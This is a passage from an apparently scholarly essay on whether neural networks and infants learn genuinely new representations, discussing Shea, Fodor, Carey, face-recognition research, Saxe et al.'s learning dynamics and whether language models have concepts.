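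The philosopher Georges Rey goes further in *Innate and Learned* (2014), arguing that bootstrapping cannot increase a mind's expressive power, the range of thoughts it can form. He relies on a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not settle whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Similarly, the first four number words fit the rule that each word means one more than the last, but they also fit a rule on which the numbers start again after six. Rey concludes that the child can choose the right rule only if she can already express it. He thinks concepts can be both innate and learned, because learning makes innate concepts available for use.

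Carey replies that Rey's sense of having a concept is empty. If people have every concept they could eventually come to use, nobody would deny that all their concepts are innate. For Carey, the important question is which concepts they can think with now. Her answer to the puzzle is that the two structures a child is matching limit which rules the child will try. But she admits that if infants turn out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases their expressive power.

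Goodman's puzzle is less of a problem for Shea, because he needs the child's generalisation only to have a cause and does not say that she has good reason for it. A nativist can still ask where the tendency to generalise in this way came from. It may well be innate, but an innate tendency to connect counting on with adding one is not an innate concept of seven.

### Two systems for faces

In his later chapter, Shea discusses how babies come to recognise people. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed that babies have two separate systems for this. CONSPEC is present at birth and contains just enough information about the arrangement of a face to make a newborn look towards faces. CONLERN learns what people look like from the faces the baby sees, and at about two months it begins to influence where she looks.

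The idea of an inborn preference for faces goes back to a 1975 study by Goren, Sarty and Wu, *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*. Forty newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, turned further to follow a moving drawing of a face than scrambled faces or a blank. Morton and Johnson say psychologists largely ignored this result, perhaps because one-month-olds showed no such preference.

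They and their colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 newborns who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap inside a large protractor while the experimenter slowly moved a white, head-shaped card to one side. The cards showed a face, a scrambled face or nothing. The experimenter shuffled them and saw only their backs, so she did not know which she was holding. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study then measured the babies' movements from video. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank card for 21.

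In another experiment, using still pictures, five-week-olds looked at faces and scrambled faces for about the same time, but ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. A single system that learned gradually would be unlikely to produce a preference that is present at birth, missing at five weeks and back at ten.

The two-system idea came from work on chicks. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) explain in *The two-process theory of face processing* that newly hatched chicks turn towards anything with the head and neck of a hen, and also learn to prefer objects they have spent time near. Damage to one part of the forebrain impairs the learned preference but not the inborn one.

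### Learning to recognise John

Suppose a baby often sees a man called John. Her visual input carries correlational information about him even before she can recognise him. According to Shea, her inborn tendency to look at faces only gives CONLERN the right input. CONLERN then picks out what stays the same across different views of John and what distinguishes him from other people. The baby ends up with a state that represents John, although none of the states it developed from did.

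Fodor might say that seeing John merely triggered the representation. Shea gives two reasons for calling it learning. The first is that the process extracts information from seeing John. If the experience were only a trigger, it would be an accident that the baby had to see John and not somebody else. Fodor faced a similar difficulty over doorknobs. On Morton and Johnson's theory, the baby has to see John because it needs to find out what his face looks like.

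Shea's other reason is that no poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* explains that in such arguments, knowledge counts as innate because it appears before the person could have had the experience needed to learn it. Newborns' tendency to follow faces is a good candidate, since they have it within an hour of birth. Evolution could have supplied the information that face-like patterns are worth looking at, but not the details of John's face, which the baby gets from seeing John.

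These reasons make it hard to deny that the baby learns what John looks like. A defender of Fodor could accept this and still deny that she learns to think about John, since that would take Fodor's "jump" from a stereotype to a concept. Carey makes a related point against other commentators, who had described a mechanism that extracts a typical pattern from a set of faces. Carey notes that the same mechanism works on meaningless checkerboards, so it cannot by itself explain how the result comes to mean anything. Shea answers with the theories of content he applied to NETtalk, on which the baby's state represents John if it is connected to him in the right way or guides how she behaves towards him, and no further jump is needed. Carey also argues that infants have an innate representation of agents, beings with goals. If so, the baby might represent John by combining *agent* with a remembered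 face, and her new representation would again be built out of old ones.

### What later studies have found

Two decades after the theory appeared, Johnson and colleagues judged that the work on newborns was broadly consistent with it. The preference for face-like patterns may not require experience of faces. According to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also show this preference.

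Researchers disagree more about what exactly newborns prefer. Some researchers suggested that newborns prefer faces because faces are easy to see with blurry vision. Johnson and colleagues reply that the arrangement of the features still matters when experimenters control for how visible the patterns are. *Face Perception During Early Infancy*, which tested newborns, 6-week-olds and 12-week-olds with the same method, found that both visibility and resemblance to a face influenced newborns. The review *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more in the upper half, and that by three months this preference has disappeared while the one for faces remains. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would fit Shea's argument quite well, because it is even less plausibly a representation of faces.

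Evidence from deprivation is harder to apply. Maurer, in *Visual Development*, reports that dense cataracts at birth alter how vision later develops, even when doctors treat them within the first few months, so early visual experience matters. But cataracts deprive a baby of much more than the sight of faces, so these cases cannot isolate the effect of seeing faces or show that CONSPEC guides what CONLERN learns.

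Shea says that Morton and Johnson's theory serves his purpose whether or not it is true, because it describes in detail how someone *could* learn a new representation. But unless the theory is at least roughly right, it does not show that babies actually learn to represent people this way.

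## Does the argument apply to today's trained networks?

In his chapter, Shea discusses small networks from the 1980s to the early 2000s. He offers them as an existence proof, since one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption of explanation-by-content. He does not claim that all networks learn this way, and he does not discuss language models, the much larger networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text.

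Some of the argument applies easily to language models, which also begin with random weights and learn by back-propagation. They are far larger than NETtalk; GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. But Shea's conclusion requires that training leave the network with new representations, and Fodor's argument was about concepts in particular. It is harder to settle whether a language model has gained new representations, and whether they are concepts, than it is for NETtalk.

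### Shea on deep networks

Shea turned to networks with many hidden layers in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021). He still treats patterns across a whole layer, not single units, as the representations. In this paper he asks what kinds of step a trained network takes, not how it came to take them.

Shea calls a step content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular input and output stand for. Someone who goes straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" takes a content-specific step, which doesn't help her draw conclusions about parrots. By contrast, the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would work equally well for meerkats. Shea thinks that a basic deep network takes mostly content-specific steps. For example, in a network that sorts photographs, one layer may turn a certain arrangement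 of edges into a certain shape, but we can't infer from this what the layer should do with a different arrangement.

A content-specific step can still make sense given what the states represent. So contents might explain the steps a trained network carries out, even if they do not explain how training produced them. The 2021 paper is therefore compatible with the chapter.

### An explanation from correlations alone

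Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how one simple kind of network learns. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs.

Their smallest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The input only identifies the item, so nothing in it makes the canary more like the salmon than like the oak.

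The mathematics separates the correlations between items and properties into independent distinctions, each with a strength *s*. If the weights start out very small, the time the network takes to learn a distinction is approximately:

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

Here τ sets the overall pace of learning, ε is each distinction's small initial strength, and ln is the natural logarithm. The network learns strong distinctions sooner than weak ones.

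We can calculate two of the strengths by hand, leaving out a scale factor that is the same for both. To pick out the animals, we give the canary and the salmon a score of 1/√2 each and the plants 0. For each property, we then add up the scores of the items that have it. The total is 2/√2 for moving and 1/√2 each for flying and swimming. The squares of these totals are 2, ½ and ½, which add up to 3, so the strength is √3, or about 1.73. To separate the canary from the salmon, we give them scores of 1/√2 and −1/√2. The scores now cancel out for moving, and the squares for flying and swimming add up to 1, so the strength is 1.

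If ε is 0.001, the network learns to pick out the animals after about 4.3τ and to tell the canary from the salmon after about 6.9τ. For a network without a hidden layer, the formula is *t* = τ ln(*s*/ε), and the network learns the two distinctions at nearly the same time, after about 7.5τ and 6.9τ respectively.

This explanation refers only to correlations, starting weights and the learning rule. It would be the same if the four items were machine parts. As with NETtalk, contents may still play a part in the explanation, because the correct answers given to the network specify which items can move. But none of those answers specifies that the canary and the salmon belong to one group.

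Saxe and colleagues also show that the data determine how similar the hidden patterns for two items become, but not which units carry the difference. Two networks that start from different random weights can spread the same difference over their units in different ways. This fits Shea's distinction between vehicles of content and developmental units.

The network is far simpler than a language model. Its hidden layer changes how it learns but does not expand what it can compute. The formula also assumes that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, which is not true of words in a text. Saxe and colleagues compare their results with an earlier simulation of a more complex network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. So the order of learning is not unique to their simple network, but the exact times do not carry over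 to language models.

### Is a feature a representation?

Researchers who study the inside of language models look for features, which are patterns of activity that correlate with something in the input, such as French text. Such a correlation is not enough to make a pattern a representation. Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets out a fuller theory of what else is needed.

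Like infotel semantics, the theory ties a state's content to the correlation that explains how the system performs its function. Egan (2020) explains in *Content is pragmatic* that the theory also requires the system to perform the function reliably, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that it allows functions to come from the system's own survival or from a designer as well. Some states represent instead by having a structure that matches that of something else, as a map does.

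Suppose a language model has a feature that is active in French text, and later layers use it to make French words more likely. Training strengthened this arrangement because it improved the model's predictions. On Shea's theory, the feature plausibly represents that the text is French.

A feature that is active in passages about lavender is a harder case, because it correlates with both a topic in the text and a plant. The model was trained to predict text, and the correlation with the plant helps explain the model's success at this only if we add that what people write about lavender reflects what the plant is like. Shea's theory favours correlations that explain success without this extra step, so the feature may represent only something about the text. Later training that rewards true answers could change what the feature represents.

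Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores whether a model trained only on text might represent the world as a map does, by having an internal structure that matches the world's. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident, arguing that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including those in the same family as Shea's.

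Egan raises a more basic objection, that cognitive science does not strictly need content. When a frog snaps at a fly, a state in its visual system correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Egan argues that Shea's theory picks the last as the state's content only because it gives theorists the simplest explanation. In her view, the correlations themselves explain why the frog succeeds, and talk of what the state represents is a convenient summary of them.

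In his replies to critics, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea argues that his choice does not depend on anyone's preferences. The frog survives because it eats food, not because the food is black. Similarly, a heavy object tips the scales because of its mass, even if its volume correlates with mass. He adds that correlations alone do not explain why some outcomes count as successes, so an explanation must also include which outcomes evolution or learning reinforced.

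This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of content is arbitrary. It less clearly answers Egan's main point, because she could include the facts about reinforcement in her explanation and still not mention content. But her view would not help Fodor, because if contents are never strictly needed to explain anything, they are not needed to explain learning. Her view would instead weaken Shea's contrast between ordinary thinking, which contents explain, and the cases of learning that they do not.

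Rupert (2021), in a commentary also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects to tying content to success. People who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Psychologists explain this with representations, although saying "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. The objection is weaker for language models, because training gives them a definite measure of success. However, some of their features may be by-products that never helped with prediction.

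### Is it a concept?

Even if a feature is a representation, it may not be a concept. Shea's chapter switches between the two because he thinks Fodor's reasons for nativism apply equally to both. That is fair in a reply to Fodor's general assumption about learning, but showing that a network can learn to represent French text does not show that it can learn something that forms part of complete thoughts, as CARBURETTOR does for the apprentice.

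Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes human concepts as labels that people hold in working memory. People can combine these labels freely and use them to draw on what they have seen, felt and done. For example, someone wondering whether a chair will fit in the car can imagine rotating the chair, without having to reason from a list of measurements.

Fisher uses this account in *Distinctively Human* to argue that language models lack concepts. They have never seen, smelled or picked lavender, so they cannot imagine it. She also thinks they have no long-term memory in which to store facts about lavender. Her claim about memory is doubtful, because Shea's 2021 paper describes a network's weights as storing a huge amount of information implicitly, in the way the network responds to its inputs.

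In November 2025, Shea replied to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. He agreed that current language models do not think in the mixed way that people do, but he did not conclude that they have no concepts. He wrote that "concept" is a theoretical term and that one could define it only as a representation that combines freely with others, in which case many more systems might have concepts. He also noted that engineers can add pictures, video or robot controls to a language model, and that even a model trained on text may learn which colours are similar.

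The narrow definition is closest to the one Fodor's argument requires. To apply it, researchers would have to check whether a feature makes the same contribution in many combinations, including ones absent from training. The broader account is harder to test. Machery (2026), reviewing *Concepts at the Interface*, asks what makes some information part of a person's store about cats, when thinking about cats can also lead her to think about poetry. If that is unclear for people, it will be hard to say what a language model would have to connect to its features.

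### Are all the possible outcomes innate?

A defender of Fodor could instead reply that training only selects among representations that were available from the start, since a network with a fixed design has a fixed range of possible weights.

This objection has more force against models that learn by weighing hypotheses. Poth (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, discusses Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's model of how children learn words. Suppose a child hears the word "fep" used for three Dalmatians. The model compares hypotheses such as "fep means Dalmatian" and "fep means dog". If the examples are chosen at random from the things a word applies to, the probability of getting them is 1/*size*ⁿ, where *size* is the number of those things and *n* is the number of examples.

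Suppose a town has 1,000 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians. The probability of drawing three particular Dalmatians as examples of "fep" is one in a thousand if the word means Dalmatian, but one in a billion if it means dog. The examples favour "Dalmatian" by a factor of a million. But the model can make this comparison only because its designers gave it both concepts. Poth concludes that Fodor's argument applies to such models.

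Perfors and other researchers distinguish between explicit hypotheses, which a learner can already state and test, and latent ones, which it could come to have. Learning can make a latent hypothesis explicit, but Rutar and colleagues say, in a passage that Poth quotes, that it cannot change the total number of explicit and latent hypotheses.

A neural network's other possible weight settings are latent. Back-propagation only reduces the current network's error and does not compare that network with a finished one that represents animals. Before training, no part of the network stands for the animals as a group or tests a hypothesis about them.

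The objection also proves too much, because a brain has a limited range of possible states too, including any that a bump on the head might produce. If a concept counted as innate just because it was among the possible outcomes, every concept that anyone could have would be innate, however they came by it. In that sense of "innate", it would be true that all concepts are innate, but that would not conflict with Shea's claim that people learn some concepts.

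Designers do build some things into a network before training. For example, they often make image networks treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This design affects what the network can easily learn, but it is not a representation of a cat or a train.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Shea's 2021 paper discusses this ability in GPT-3 and compares GPT-3 with networks trained on many related reward problems. After that training, such a network can work out which pictures bring rewards in a new problem, again without changing its weights. On Shea's account, training has prepared these networks to deal with whole sequences of inputs.

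Suppose a user tells a model in a prompt that robins and sparrows are flurg and that salmon are not, then asks about eagles. If the model already represents birds, "flurg" is a sensible answer given what the examples represent. This kind of learning would be explicable-by-content, unlike the training that first gave the model its representation of birds. It would also closely resemble Fodor's card experiment.

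Shea does not draw this contrast himself, and a correct answer would not establish it, because the model might be relying on some other association between the words. Researchers would have to check whether a feature for birds contributes to the answer. Shea cites evidence that some parts of language models perform fairly general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing. Operations like these are good candidates for steps of reasoning because they do not depend on what the particular words mean.

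### Why the training data are not enough

If training is not a series of reasoned steps, it seems to follow that the meaning of the training data does not determine what a network represents. Shea does not draw this conclusion from his argument, but the simple networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed illustrate it well.

Partway through training, their network begins to predict that salmon can fly. It has started to treat salmon as animals but has not yet separated birds from fish. The training data contain no examples of salmon flying, and a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake when trained on the same data.

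A network can also fail to learn a category that is present in its data. Saxe and colleagues consider a group of *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*f features, hidden among *N*ₒ items and *N*f features in all. Whether the network learns the group depends on a quantity they call coherence:

*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more common the shared features are inside the group than outside it. If the group's coherence, *C*, is 1 or less, the network does not learn the group. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a group of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. A group of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network does not learn it.

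The same caution applies to language models, although they do not follow these formulas. A developer who trains a model on thousands of polite answers cannot conclude from the answers alone that it represents politeness. The model may have learned only to produce phrases that polite people use. To find out, researchers have to look for a pattern of activity that occurs with politeness even when those phrases are absent, then change the pattern to see whether the model's answers change. According to Shea's 2025 reply, this kind of research is still at an early stage.
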